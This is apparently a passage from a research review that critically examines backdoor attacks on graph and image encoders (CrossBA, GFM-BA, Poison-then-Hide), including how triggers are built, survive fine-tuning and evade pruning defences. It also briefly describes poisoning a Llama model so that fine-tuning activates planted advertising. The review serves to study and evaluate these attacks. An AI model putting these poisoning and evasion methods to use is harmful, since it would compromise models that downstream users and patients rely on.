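| Cross-domain | Amazon-Photo → Cora or CiteSeer | Products → papers | Joint purchases → citations |
| Cross-task | ENZYMES → Cora or CiteSeer | Enzymes → papers | Many small molecular graphs → one citation network |

The cross-distribution and cross-class contexts also include CiteSeer and the two Amazon networks. The domains differ greatly in structure, with about 31 links per node in Amazon-Photo and two in Cora.

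The learning objective changes in every row, because pretraining has no labels and the downstream task does. Despite its name, the cross-task context differs from the cross-domain one mainly in pretraining on enzymes instead of products. ENZYMES is a dataset for classifying whole graphs, but pretraining never uses its six classes. The prompt methods also turn classifying a node into classifying the small graph around it.

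### Equal lengths, different meanings

CiteSeer describes each paper with 3,703 numbers, compared with Cora's 1,433. Lyu and colleagues list 767 for both Amazon-Photo and Amazon-Computers. This may be a copying error, because their table also gives the two datasets the same number of links, which contradicts their text.

An encoder accepts only one length of input, so the features of every dataset are compressed to 100 numbers with singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds the combinations of features that vary most within a dataset and describes each node by its values on the top 100. The first number might separate theoretical papers from applied ones in Cora, and cameras from lenses in Amazon-Photo, and even its sign is arbitrary. A trigger whose first number is 0.5 therefore has the right length for both datasets, but the 0.5 means something unrelated in each.

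*Text-Free Multi-domain Graph Pre-training* (2024) therefore matches the lengths first, then uses learned adjustments for each domain to match the meanings. In their survey of graph models, Wang and colleagues warn that SVD and similar methods may fail to preserve meaning when a model is applied to an entirely new domain.

A shared feature format may be enough for a backdoor to transfer, because the trigger only needs to produce the same response from the encoder, whereas an ordinary classifier has to learn what the features mean in the new dataset. The remaining difficulty is that the encoder mixes the trigger's features with those of the surrounding nodes, which are different in the new dataset.

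The compression may also make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. The trigger's features have the same length as the encoder's input, so the attacker apparently chooses the 100 compressed numbers directly. Someone attacking a real citation network could add a paper with chosen keywords, but might not find keywords that compress to the required numbers.

ENZYMES has only 18 features, so SVD can't extract 100 independent numbers from them. Lyu and colleagues do not explain how they filled the remaining 82. If they used zeros, the encoder would have learned nothing from clean enzyme data about most of the numbers it later receives from Cora.

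### From a fixed target to the trigger's own embedding

Zhang and colleagues' attack, GCBA, is similar to the latent backdoor. The attacker collects a few nodes from a target class, such as papers on computer security, and trains the encoder to give any node with the trigger a similar embedding. This works well when the attacker's nodes come from the same network as the downstream data. Across five datasets and three contrastive methods, the version that modifies a finished encoder had success rates of 82% to 100% and flip rates of 77% to 100%. The attack also tolerated some change in the objective. When the victim used a different contrastive method from the attacker's, it kept more than 80% of its original success rate in 23 of 30 cases.

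In the cross-context tests, the attacker has no nodes from the downstream class, so Lyu and colleagues gave GCBA a substitute target. They clustered the embeddings of clean pretraining graphs and used the centre of one cluster. The GCBA_R variant picks the cluster at random, and GCBA_M picks the cluster whose centre is furthest from the others.

Either target is a fixed vector computed from the pretraining data. Downstream, the trigger is attached to different graphs and the user adds a prompt, so the embeddings of the triggered graphs may move away from that target. The user also sets the class boundaries with new data, and a cluster of product graphs need not match any class of papers.

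CrossBA uses the embedding of the trigger itself as the target. The trigger is a small graph of three linked nodes, which the attacker attaches to one node of the input graph. The backdoor part of the training loss is

backdoor loss = −similarity(triggered graph, trigger alone) + λ × similarity(triggered graph, same graph without trigger)

Minimising the first term pulls triggered graphs towards the trigger's embedding. The second term, with a small weight λ, pushes them away from their clean versions. The attacker adjusts both the encoder and the trigger's features, while other loss terms keep the encoder's behaviour on clean graphs close to normal.

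An encoder that fully achieved this would ignore the rest of the graph whenever the trigger was present, so a triggered graph would get the same embedding whether its other nodes were cameras or papers. The attacker doesn't need to know the downstream classes for this, but also can't choose which one triggered graphs are assigned to. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* that triggered graphs end up in a fixed but unknown class.

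### The theorem behind CrossBA

Lyu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect transfer. They adapt a bound from Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, which is related to the domain adaptation bound discussed earlier. The distance between two distributions is here the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

MMD² = average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new

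If the two distributions coincide, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

In simplified notation, Theorem 1 is

downstream backdoor loss ≤ clean pretraining loss + 2√d₁ + 2√d₂ + C

where

- d₁ = 2B − the average similarity between altered copies of the trigger and triggered pretraining graphs
- d₂ = 2B − the average similarity between triggered pretraining graphs and triggered downstream graphs with a prompt
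- B = √n × (n − 1) × K × F

Here n is the number of nodes in a graph, K limits how fast the encoder's output can change, and F limits the size of the node features. The constant C covers the encoder's complexity and the lowest loss an ideal encoder could reach.

Greater similarity lowers the bound. The attacker can reduce d₁ by tuning the trigger, and a prompt can reduce d₂ by making downstream graphs look more like pretraining graphs to the encoder. Lyu and colleagues conclude that prompts that help the encoder with its ordinary task also help the backdoor transfer.

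The theorem doesn't establish this, because a lower upper bound on the loss need not mean a lower loss. The bound also stays above zero when the two distributions coincide. One reason is that the proof subtracts the average similarity between old and new data once instead of twice. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each group and between them, the squared distance should be 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0, but the proof's formula gives 0.8. Subtracting it twice would not fix the problem, because the theorem also replaces both within-group averages with B, which can be far larger than either.

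The bound is very loose for plausible values. For graphs of 25 nodes with K × F = 1, B is 5 × 24 = 120. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, as they do for the kind of similarity function used elsewhere in the proof, d₂ is between 239 and 240. The term 2√d₂ is then about 31, and even a perfect prompt could lower it by only 0.06. The term for d₁ adds another 31. The loss as defined in the proof can never exceed 0, so a bound of about 60 does not constrain it.

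The proof also assumes a simpler encoder, a graph isomorphism network, which adds up the features of neighbouring nodes in fixed proportions. The experiments use a graph attention network (GAT) and a graph transformer (GT), which learn how much weight to give each node.

### A prompt that fits clean graphs may not fit triggered ones

The argument about prompts has a further gap. Lyu and colleagues prove that some prompt makes clean downstream graphs as similar as possible to clean pretraining graphs, but the user trains a prompt to classify a small set of labelled examples rather than to maximize this similarity. The user also never sees triggered graphs in training, although d₂ depends on their similarity.

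The inference nearly holds for the simplest encoder in the proofs, which has one linear layer and sums over all nodes. The trigger adds almost the same amount to every graph's embedding, and a separate prompt graph adds another fixed amount. A prompt that closes the gap between the average clean embeddings therefore also closes most of the gap between the average triggered ones. The remaining gap comes from the features of the node the trigger is attached to.

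The inference can fail completely if the encoder is nonlinear. Suppose the encoder squares a single number. The clean input is 1 in pretraining and 3 downstream, the trigger adds 2, and the prompt adds a learned number.

| Setting | Clean embedding | Triggered embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, input 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Downstream, input 3, prompt −2 | 1 | 9 |
| Downstream, input 3, prompt −4 | 1 | 1 |

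Both prompts match the clean embeddings perfectly, but only the prompt of −2 preserves the trigger's effect. With the prompt of −4, the encoder no longer distinguishes a triggered input from a clean one.

A direct test of whether prompts help the backdoor would compare the same backdoored encoder with and without a prompt, but Lyu and colleagues do not report this comparison. They varied the number of nodes in ProG's prompt graph on CiteSeer, and the success rate stayed above 90%. That result is compatible with prompts either helping the backdoor or making no difference.

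### What the tests found

Lyu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the downstream model assigns a triggered input to the same class as the target embedding. For CrossBA, the target embedding is the trigger's own embedding. The attack success rate therefore measures whether triggered inputs are assigned to the same class, whichever class that is.

The table summarises CrossBA's results. Each test combines a downstream dataset, a prompt method and one of the two encoder designs.

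| Context | Tests | Lowest success rate | Average success rate | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-distribution | 36 | 90% | 99.2% | 4 points |
| Cross-class | 36 | 94% | 99.8% | 5 points |
| Cross-dataset | 24 | 93% | 99.1% | 6 points |
| Cross-domain | 24 | 99% | 99.9% | 4 points |
| Cross-task | 12 | 87% | 97.6% | 1 point |

(The paper's text gives minimum success rates of 83%, 85% and 87% in different places. The lowest rate in its tables is 87%.)

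The success rate did not fall steadily as the contexts became more different. It was slightly higher from products to papers than within a single dataset. But most results were near 100%, so a moderate effect of distribution shift would be hard to detect. The two lowest rates, both 87%, came from encoders pretrained on ENZYMES, but the rate was at least 97% in the other ten tests with ENZYMES.

The cross-domain tests also run only from Amazon-Photo to the citation networks. A trigger that works on products with many links may stand out more when attached to a paper with few. Transfer from Cora to Amazon-Photo could be harder, since a node's additional neighbours might dilute the trigger.

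The losses of a few points in clean accuracy are weak evidence about the effect of the backdoor itself. In one test, the backdoored model was 90% accurate and the untampered one 64%, and there is no obvious reason why a backdoor would improve ordinary performance. The attacker's extra training may have improved the encoder, or the results may vary considerably from run to run.

### High success rates with collapsed accuracy

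The two GCBA variants reached a success rate of at least 90% in 53 of 264 tests. But in 40 of those 53, clean accuracy was more than 6 points below that of an untampered model, and often much further below. The table gives four examples.

| Test | GCBA variant: success | Clean accuracy | CrossBA: success | Clean accuracy | Untampered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-distribution, CiteSeer, ProG with GT | 96% | 35% | 100% | 82% | 82% |
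| Cross-domain, Cora, ProG with GAT | 100% | 18% | 100% | 73% | 58% |
| Cross-domain, CiteSeer, ProG with GT | 100% | 40% | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| Cross-task, Cora, ProG-Meta with GT | 100% | 51% | 100% | 91% | 91% |

The first three rows show GCBA_R and the last shows GCBA_M. Cora has seven classes, so 18% accuracy is not much better than guessing.

With ProG-Meta, the GCBA models often had a clean accuracy of exactly 50% and a success rate of exactly 0% or 100%. A model would produce these figures if it gave every input the same answer and the two classes were equally common. The success rate would be 100% if that answer was the target class and 0% otherwise. In both cases the flip rate would be zero, because the trigger would not change any predictions.

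Distribution shift can't be the main reason for GCBA's poor results, since its variants also failed in the cross-distribution tests, where the shift was mildest. With GraphPrompt, their success rate averaged 12% in those tests and 18% in the cross-domain tests. An arbitrary cluster centre may be a poor target even for data from the same network.

The GCBA variants may also have lost some accuracy because they followed the original attack's settings and updated the encoder in steps ten times larger than CrossBA's. CrossBA works better in these tests, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a fixed target with the trigger's own embedding.

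### An ablation that mixes transfer with evasion

An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to find out what each part contributes. Lyu and colleagues tested three reduced versions of CrossBA:

- One used a fixed trigger and a fixed target embedding.
- One no longer kept the encoder's clean embeddings close to those of an untampered encoder.
- One no longer kept the trigger's features similar to those of the node it was attached to.

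Every removal reduced the success rate. In the cross-task tests with GraphPrompt, it fell from 90% to below 20% whichever part was missing.

All of these tests used the PruneG defence, which deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features. If the trigger no longer resembles its neighbour, PruneG can delete the link between them before the graph reaches the encoder. A low success rate in that case does not show whether the backdoor survived the change of data. The fixed trigger, likewise, may have been easier to detect, harder to transfer or both. Repeating the ablation without the defence would separate these explanations.

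The cross-task part of the ablation also used milder conditions than the main tests. The main tests used pretraining graphs from ENZYMES, while the ablation used a graph-classification dataset built from one of the ordinary networks. So the 90% for the full attack is not comparable with the earlier cross-task results.

### How much structure alone changes an encoder's output

CrossBA's tests change features, classes and structure together in the larger contexts. *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines structure separately, in graph models without backdoors. It analyzes how much a fixed encoder's output can change between two graphs when the labels depend only on how the nodes are connected.

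They treat each graph as a sample from a graphon, a function that gives the strength of the link between any two types of node. Two graphs of different sizes can come from the same graphon, much as two opinion polls of different sizes can sample the same population. For a message-passing encoder, their bound is

change in output ≤ K × (1 + P) × (s₁ + m + s₂)

K again limits how much the encoder's output changes when its input changes. P does the same for the positional encoding, a list of numbers that represents each node's position in the graph. The sampling errors s₁ and s₂ measure how far each graph is from its graphon, and m is the mismatch between the two graphons after matching their node types.

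Sampling errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n as graphs grow, so their bound for a graph of 2,048 nodes is about a quarter of that for one of 128. The mismatch m does not shrink, so larger graphs can't make up for a real difference in structure.

The bound applies to a backdoor if both graphs contain the trigger. Suppose K × (1 + P) is 5, the two sampling errors are 0.01 each and the mismatch is 0.05. The output then changes by at most 5 × 0.07 = 0.35. If the output is the lead of the attacker's class over the next class, a lead of 0.5 in the first graph is still at least 0.15 in the second.

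However, K also limits how strongly the encoder can react to the trigger. An encoder with a small K gives stable outputs across networks but may hardly respond to three extra nodes. A transferable backdoor needs an encoder that is very sensitive to the trigger and insensitive to everything around it. CrossBA trains the encoder for this combination, but K cannot describe it because a single number covers every kind of change in the input.

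Zhu and colleagues also tested a model on eight classes of synthetic graphs, each generated from its own graphon. The model's error was below 5% on the original test graphs. When they replaced half of those graphs with ones from altered graphons, error stayed about the same on the remaining originals but rose sharply on the replacements, even with the smallest alteration. A change in structure alone can therefore make an ordinary classifier much less accurate.

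Another experiment shifted the training data towards larger graphs while keeping the total number of nodes the same. The measured distance between training and test data fell steadily, but the test error fell at first and then rose. The model did well on the largest graphs and increasingly badly on small ones, which had become rare in training. So a smaller distance between two datasets does not guarantee better transfer, even when the distance measure is designed for graphs.

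The bound can't predict CrossBA's success rates on Cora because it applies to dense graphs, and only about 0.15% of possible pairs of papers in Cora are linked. It also leaves out features such as keywords, while CrossBA's attacker tunes the trigger's features. A more direct experiment would keep Cora's papers and classes, rearrange its citations and measure the same backdoor's success rate before and after the change.

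## Graph foundation models: when the trigger works but the resulting class is unknown

CrossBA, the attack on graph encoders by Lyu and colleagues, counts as successful if all triggered inputs reach the same class, whichever class that is. Most attackers would care which one. If a bank's model sorts accounts into "legitimate" and "fraudulent", a trigger that always leads to "fraudulent" has a 100% success rate but is useless to a fraudster. Luo and colleagues raise this objection in a paper released in November 2025 and published by the AAAI conference in 2026, and propose an attack, GFM-BA, that is meant to let the attacker choose the class.

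### Pretraining on several networks and holding one out

Developers pretrain a graph foundation model on graphs from several domains so that others can adapt it to new ones. Luo and colleagues attack three such models, GCOPE, MDGPT and SAMGPT. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduce GCOPE in *All in One and One for All* after finding that pretraining on a single network can make a model worse on a different kind of network. GCOPE converts all features to the same length and gives each dataset an extra node, linked to every node in that dataset and to the other datasets' extra nodes, so messages can pass between otherwise separate graphs. MDGPT comes from *Text-Free Multi-domain Graph Pre-training*, and SAMGPT also adjusts for differences in graph structure.

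The experiments use three citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed) and two networks of Amazon products (Photo and Computers). Each model is pretrained on four of them and adapted to the fifth with five labelled nodes per class. The pretraining data therefore always include at least one network of the same kind as the held-out one, such as Computers when Photo is held out, or CiteSeer and PubMed when Cora is. This makes the shift milder than in CrossBA's original tests, which went from products to papers.

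Luo and colleagues argue that earlier graph attacks relied on three conditions that graph foundation models break:

- The attacker knows the downstream labels while planting the backdoor.
- The training graphs and the downstream graphs come from the same domain.
- Nobody changes the model's weights afterwards.

CrossBA had already dropped the first two conditions.

### A fixed class and a chosen class

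The fixed-class test uses CrossBA's own measure of success, while the chosen-class test requires triggered nodes to reach the class the attacker wants. These are the results for GCOPE with a frozen encoder:

| Held-out network | Classes | CrossBA, fixed | CrossBA, chosen | GFM-BA, fixed | GFM-BA, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 100% | 14.29% | 100% | 90.40% |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 100% | 16.67% | 100% | 89.06% |
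| PubMed | 3 | 100% | 33.33% | 100% | 100% |
| Photo | 8 | 74.00% | 9.25% | 93.20% | 84.53% |
| Computers | 10 | 79.80% | 7.98% | 94.40% | 78.54% |

CrossBA's chosen-class scores on the citation networks are exactly 1/7, 1/6 and 1/3. On Photo the score is 74.00 ÷ 8 = 9.25. The same division reproduces all 35 chosen-class scores the paper gives for CrossBA and the two GCBA variants, along with their standard deviations.

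This pattern would be very unlikely if the scores were separate measurements. A triggered node always ends up in exactly one class, so the shares of triggered nodes in Photo's eight classes add up to 100% and average 12.5%, however the model behaves. The reported 9.25% is lower, and it fits an average of the fixed-class rate for one class and zero for the other seven. Choosing a target at random for each run wouldn't produce these numbers either, because CrossBA would then score 0% or 100% in each run on Cora, and the standard deviation could not be zero.

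The chosen-class scores for CrossBA therefore add nothing to the fixed-class scores and the number of classes. They give the chance that a trigger that sends inputs to one unknown class will send them to the class an attacker has picked at random. This is a reasonable way to express the objection, but the 67 to 91 point advantage that Luo and colleagues report for GFM-BA is the difference between a measured score and a calculated one.

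The comparison also favors GFM-BA because its attacker may query the finished model to find a suitable trigger. A fairer test would have let CrossBA's attacker plant several triggers with different target embeddings and try each one, as NeuBA's attackers did with six triggers for text.

*Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested CrossBA with a class chosen in advance, on three models that combine graphs with text. Its success rate averaged 42% over twelve tests and ranged from 26% to 77%. On Cora, which has seven classes, it reached 32% to 36%, more than twice the one in seven expected by chance, although clean accuracy fell below 20% in two of the three models. The attacker picked the class before poisoning the victim's training data, so these figures don't show how well CrossBA works when the attacker doesn't know the classes beforehand. The success rate for a chosen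 class has to be measured, because the number of classes does not determine it.

### Which networks are harder to reach

The fixed-class scores are evidence about transfer. Across the three models, CrossBA averaged 98% when the held-out network was a citation network and 85% when it was a product network. The lower scores could mean that a product's many neighbours dilute the trigger. But the product networks also have more classes, so each class may occupy a smaller region of the embedding space, which the trigger would be less likely to hit.

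CrossBA reduced clean accuracy more than in its original tests, at least in one model. GFM-BA leaves the encoder unchanged, so its clean accuracy can serve as the untampered baseline. CrossBA's clean accuracy was less than 5 points below this baseline with GCOPE and SAMGPT, but 11 to 23 points below it with MDGPT. On CiteSeer, the MDGPT model attacked with CrossBA classified only 38% of clean nodes correctly. This model may have put some triggered nodes in the fixed class because it was putting many nodes there anyway. The paper doesn't report the flip rates needed to check this.

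### How GFM-BA responds to each difference

GFM-BA trains a small network, the trigger generator, while the pretrained encoder stays frozen. The generator receives the features of the node under attack and a target embedding, and it outputs the features of a three-node trigger. In simplified notation, training minimises

−similarity(triggered embedding, target embedding) − α × similarity(trigger features, node features) + β × instability

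The attacker doesn't know the downstream classes, so they train the generator to reach 500 different target embeddings instead of one. The method picks these targets from the embeddings of the pretraining nodes, each time taking the one furthest from those already picked. After deployment, the attacker tries triggers for different targets until one produces the wanted class. Luo and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this by publishing dummy papers that cite a target paper and watching a public ranking, or by creating fake shop accounts and watching the recommendations.

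They prove that this way of picking targets covers more classes when the classes lie further apart, provided each class is densest at its centre. The proof applies to classes in the sampled data, here the pretraining graphs. Whether the targets also cover the classes of the held-out network depends on how similar that network is to the pretraining graphs.

The paper does not report how many queries the attacker needs, which matters in practice. If a seventh of the 500 targets lead to the wanted class, an attacker who tries them in random order needs about 7 attempts on average. If only five targets do, the average rises to about 84, which would require many dummy papers.

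To handle the change of domain, the generator makes each trigger resemble the node it is attached to. A fixed trigger tuned on product data may not resemble nodes that represent papers, so a filter like PruneG could cut it off. With GCOPE on Cora, such a filter reduced CrossBA's fixed-class success from 100% to 52% and left GFM-BA's at 100%. On Photo, GFM-BA's success rose from 93% to 100% after filtering, possibly because the filter removed some ordinary neighbours that were diluting the trigger.

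The instability term is meant to keep the attack working after fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues blend pairs of pretraining graphs to imitate unfamiliar data, then estimate how much each of the encoder's weights matters to the pretraining loss on the blends. They make five altered encoders by adding random noise to the 20% of weights that matter most, and train the generator to produce triggers that work on all five. The trigger's effect should then depend mostly on weights that fine-tuning hardly changes.

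This assumes that fine-tuning will move the weights most important to pretraining. In a preliminary experiment, fine-tuning a model on Cora changed most weights very little. The accompanying theorem offers less support than it appears to, because it shows that some changes to the weights leave the output for some input almost the same, but not that fine-tuning makes such changes.

### Results and ablations

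With SAMGPT and MDGPT, GFM-BA reached the chosen class at least 93% of the time on every network. It did worse with GCOPE. On Computers, the chosen-class rate was 79%, even though the fixed-class rate was 94%. Some classes were evidently harder to reach than others, even with 500 targets available.

Luo and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, using SAMGPT. Each row of the table uses a different test, so the rows cannot be compared.

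| Part removed | Test | Photo: full → reduced | Computers: full → reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among targets | Chosen class | 99.8% → 12.5% | 100% → 10.0% |
| Triggers adapted to the node | Fixed class, after filtering | 86.0% → 69.0% | 84.6% → 53.2% |
| Protection against fine-tuning | Fixed class, after fine-tuning | 98.2% → 94.2% | 98.6% → 96.4% |

The reduced scores in the first row are exactly 1/8 and 1/10, so they seem to come from the same division as CrossBA's. The second row shows that adapted triggers get past the filter more often, but not whether they transfer better without a filter. CrossBA's ablation had the same problem.

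In the third row, the 98.2% for Photo conflicts with the 96.0% in the paper's main fine-tuning result. The higher figure matches a separate test in which the instability term had ten times its usual weight. If the starting point is 96.0%, the protection makes a difference of about 2 points on Photo instead of 4.

### How much fine-tuning weakened the attacks

Luo and colleagues then let the downstream user fine-tune the encoder. The table shows the fixed-class success rates after fine-tuning and the drop from the rates with a frozen encoder.

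| Model and network | CrossBA | Loss | GFM-BA | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMGPT, Cora | 90.5% | 4.7 points | 98.7% | 1.3 points |
| SAMGPT, Photo | 87.4% | 9.4 points | 96.0% | 4.0 points |
| SAMGPT, Computers | 91.4% | 0.6 points | 98.6% | 1.4 points |
| MDGPT, Cora | 93.8% | 1.4 points | 99.3% | 0.7 points |
| MDGPT, Photo | 78.0% | 4.6 points | 97.8% | 0.6 points |
| MDGPT, Computers | 79.6% | 2.4 points | 98.4% | 0.8 points |

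CrossBA has no protection against fine-tuning, yet it lost only 0.6 to 9.4 points, and in one of the six tests it lost less than GFM-BA. Several of these losses are too small to interpret. Photo and Computers have 100 test nodes each, so a loss of 0.6 points is a total of three nodes over five runs, and the standard deviation of CrossBA's results between runs was 8 to 17 points.

Changing the weights therefore did little to stop the attacks here, although it destroyed the latent backdoor in face recognition. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. The face recognition developer had about 6,000 images, while five labelled nodes per class total 35 for Cora and 50 for Computers. So few examples may not change the encoder much, and Luo and colleagues do not report whether fine-tuning improved clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled nodes could weaken either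 attack more.

The test also doesn't show whether triggered nodes stay in the attacker's chosen class. Fine-tuning could move all of them from one class to another while the fixed-class rate remained at 100%. A GFM-BA attacker could respond by querying the model again, but a CrossBA attacker with a single trigger could not.

### Can an unmodified model have a backdoor?

GFM-BA trains only a trigger generator and leaves the clean encoder unchanged. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who releases a compromised model, but the model in their experiments is identical to the one an honest developer would release. Anyone with a copy of the encoder and suitable graphs could train the generator. Whether this counts as a backdoor depends on whether the term is defined by tampering with the model or by how the model behaves.

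On the first view, GFM-BA produces adversarial inputs, meaning inputs altered to make an ordinary model fail. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues defines a backdoor pattern as a trigger for behaviour in a poisoned model, and an adversarial example as a modified input that causes errors at deployment. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction, and classifies even a universal patch, which works on any image, as an attack on the deployed model only.

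CrossBA is a backdoor under these definitions because it changes the encoder's weights during pretraining. Luo and colleagues write that it degenerates into an adversarial attack because it can't control the resulting class, but adversarial inputs can also target a chosen class.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) defend the second view in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. Under their definition, a model has a backdoor if it is accurate on clean inputs but a single transformation makes it assign most inputs to a target class, without changing how a person would classify them. The definition applies whether or not anyone planted the weakness. They found such "natural backdoors" in all 56 normally trained models they examined. In one text classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the film reviews tested.

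GFM-BA fits most of this definition. Its triggers differ from node to node, but Tao and colleagues allow this because one fixed function generates them. Their condition about human judgement is harder to apply, since it isn't obvious whether a person would still put a paper in the same field after an attacker added three invented neighbours to its citations.

The behavioural definition is useful for working out what could go wrong with a deployed model, but the origin of the behaviour matters more for understanding transfer. In CrossBA, a planted association survives a change of data. In GFM-BA, inputs designed against one encoder still work after someone adapts it. This is less surprising, because adversarial examples often transfer even between models with different designs.

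An attacker is also in a stronger position when the attack does not require changing the model. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that universal adversarial perturbations can force a chosen label without access to training, whereas a comparable backdoor requires the attacker to alter the model first. A developer could detect CrossBA by comparing a downloaded encoder with a trusted copy. The same check would find nothing after GFM-BA, and the weakness would remain even if the encoder came from an honest provider.

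## Image encoders whose weights are all retrained

The attacks on graph models lost little effectiveness when the user fine-tuned the encoder, but that user had at most 50 labelled nodes. Developers who adapt image encoders often have thousands of examples. Fine-tuning on that scale removed the latent backdoor completely, and new images can weaken a trigger even if no weights change. Jin and colleagues measured both effects using Poison-then-Hide, an attack designed to survive the retraining of every layer. They tested it on data ranging from new samples of the same kind to a different style of digit.

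### Why full fine-tuning tends to remove a backdoor

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), a user fine-tunes a backdoored classifier of German traffic signs on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. An ordinary BadNets backdoor fades gradually, while a backdoor that the attacker wrote directly into the weights disappears after one pass through the Belgian data.

*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes such losses to the absence of the trigger from downstream images, which leaves nothing to maintain the association. The results for text seem to contradict this, since NeuBA's triggers lasted longest when nothing like them appeared in the fine-tuning data. The difference may be due to how the two kinds of model process a trigger. A rare word has its own embedding, which hardly changes if the word never occurs during fine-tuning. A patch on a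 photograph passes through the same filters as the rest of the picture, so fine-tuning those filters also changes the response to the patch.

Wang and colleagues therefore look for a trigger that already makes a clean encoder represent an image much as it represents the target class. Real images of that class in the downstream data can then help preserve the association between trigger and class. Their attack succeeded almost 100% of the time on most of the six downstream tasks they tested, although the user fine-tuned the whole model. The attacker needs no downstream data, only unlabelled public images and up to ten images of the target class from the internet, but the downstream task must include that class. Jin and colleagues cite this attack but do not test it, so their comparison omits at least one earlier attack built for full fine-tuning.

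### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Two of the attacks they do test try to make fine-tuning help the attacker. Ning, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hibernated Backdoor*, train a model so that the gradients from clean examples carry as much information as possible about the gradients from triggered ones. Training on the ordinary task then also teaches the model the backdoor. The method is related to the gradient matching used on language models, and it assumes that the attacker can collect data distributed like the victim's. In their tests on small image datasets, the attack succeeded 90% to 99% of the time after fine-tuning. Unlike the latent backdoor, it worked better when the user retrained more layers.

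The effect can depend closely on the fine-tuning data. In a variant of this attack, Ning and colleagues matched the gradients to handwritten digits with a white border. Fine-tuning on ordinary digits left the success rate at 0.4%, while fine-tuning on bordered digits raised it to 99.8%. When 40% of the fine-tuning digits had borders, the rate was 5%, and at 80% it was 57%.

The other attack, FAB, comes from *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models. During poisoning, the attacker repeatedly simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that the unwanted behaviour appears after fine-tuning. In the main version, the fine-tuned model may, for example, mention McDonald's in its answers without any trigger in the input. Jin and colleagues test FAB on images with a trigger, which makes it a backdoor in the usual sense.

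Jin and colleagues write that FAB assumes strong similarity between pretraining and the downstream task, but Gloaguen and colleagues report that the attacker needs no knowledge of the user's dataset and gains nothing by simulating fine-tuning on a similar one. They simulated fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. In a small Llama model, the planted advertising appeared in 48% of answers after fine-tuning on medical questions, 28% after mathematics and 11% after programming, but only 0.1% after fine-tuning on a version of Alpaca itself. They attribute this failure to Alpaca teaching the model to answer general requests without advertising, which directly conflicts with the attack. Similar data can therefore hurt an attack if it teaches the opposite of the planted behaviour.

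Poison-then-Hide combines simulated fine-tuning with training on the downstream task. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of a clean model and searches for one faint pattern that makes all of them choose the target class. The attacker then trains the encoder on the ordinary task and the backdoor together, using a small dataset that stands in for the victim's. A last round of training keeps the backdoor inactive until the victim fine-tunes the model.

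### Where the data change in each test

The flip rate is more informative than the ordinary success rate for these comparisons because it counts only inputs from other classes that the trigger itself moves into the target class.

The tests differ in how far the data change and also in when they change.

| Test | Attacker's data | Victim's fine-tuning data | Images in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | Camelyon17 or RESISC | Other images from the same dataset | Same dataset |
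| New hospital | Camelyon17 | Three Camelyon17 hospitals | A fourth hospital |
| New aerial dataset | RESISC | UC Merced | UC Merced |
| New digit style, same model | SVHN | SVHN | MNIST |
| New digit style, new fine-tuning | SVHN | MNIST | MNIST |

In the hospital test, the data distribution shifts after fine-tuning. In the aerial test, it shifts between the attacker's preparation and the victim's fine-tuning, and the victim then uses the model on data similar to the fine-tuning data. The digit tests cover both situations. Ordering the tests by the size of the shift is partly a judgement, since nobody has measured all these shifts on one scale.

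### A new hospital

Camelyon17 consists of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The version in *WILDS* (2020) cuts the slides into small patches, and the model predicts whether the centre of each patch contains tumour tissue. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) names staining as the main difference between hospitals and also lists imaging procedures and patients.

These differences can lower accuracy greatly even without an attack. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a classifier trained from scratch on patches from three of the hospitals was right on 96.6% of new patches from the same hospitals, but on 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the other two.

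Jin and colleagues chose "no tumour" as the target class, so a successful trigger hides a cancer. With ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, the flip rate at the new hospital was 71.81%. For separate samples from the familiar hospitals, they report only the ordinary success rate, 97.8%. Half of the patches belong to the target class, so this corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 95%. The backdoor was therefore noticeably weaker at the new hospital but kept most of its effect.

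The ordinary success rate at the new hospital was 91.94%. If nearly all healthy patches stayed in the "no tumour" class, about 84% of triggered tumour patches must have ended up in that class too. Even without a trigger, the model would have missed about 12% of the tumour patches, which accounts for the gap between 84% and the flip rate.

### A new set of aerial images

RESISC and UC Merced both contain aerial photographs sorted by type of scene, with 45 and 21 classes respectively. Both include the target class, "parking lot". To check that the datasets differ, Jin and colleagues compared their embeddings. On a common measure of distance between two sets of images, the two datasets were 0.159 apart, compared with 0.015 for two halves of RESISC.

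The backdoor still transferred very well. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with ordinary success rates for separate samples and flip rates for the changed data.

| Attack | Camelyon17, separate samples: success | New hospital: flip rate | RESISC, separate samples: success | UC Merced: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 97.8% | 71.81% | 87.1% | 87.46% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 97.3% | 63.26% | 12.3% | 12.33% |
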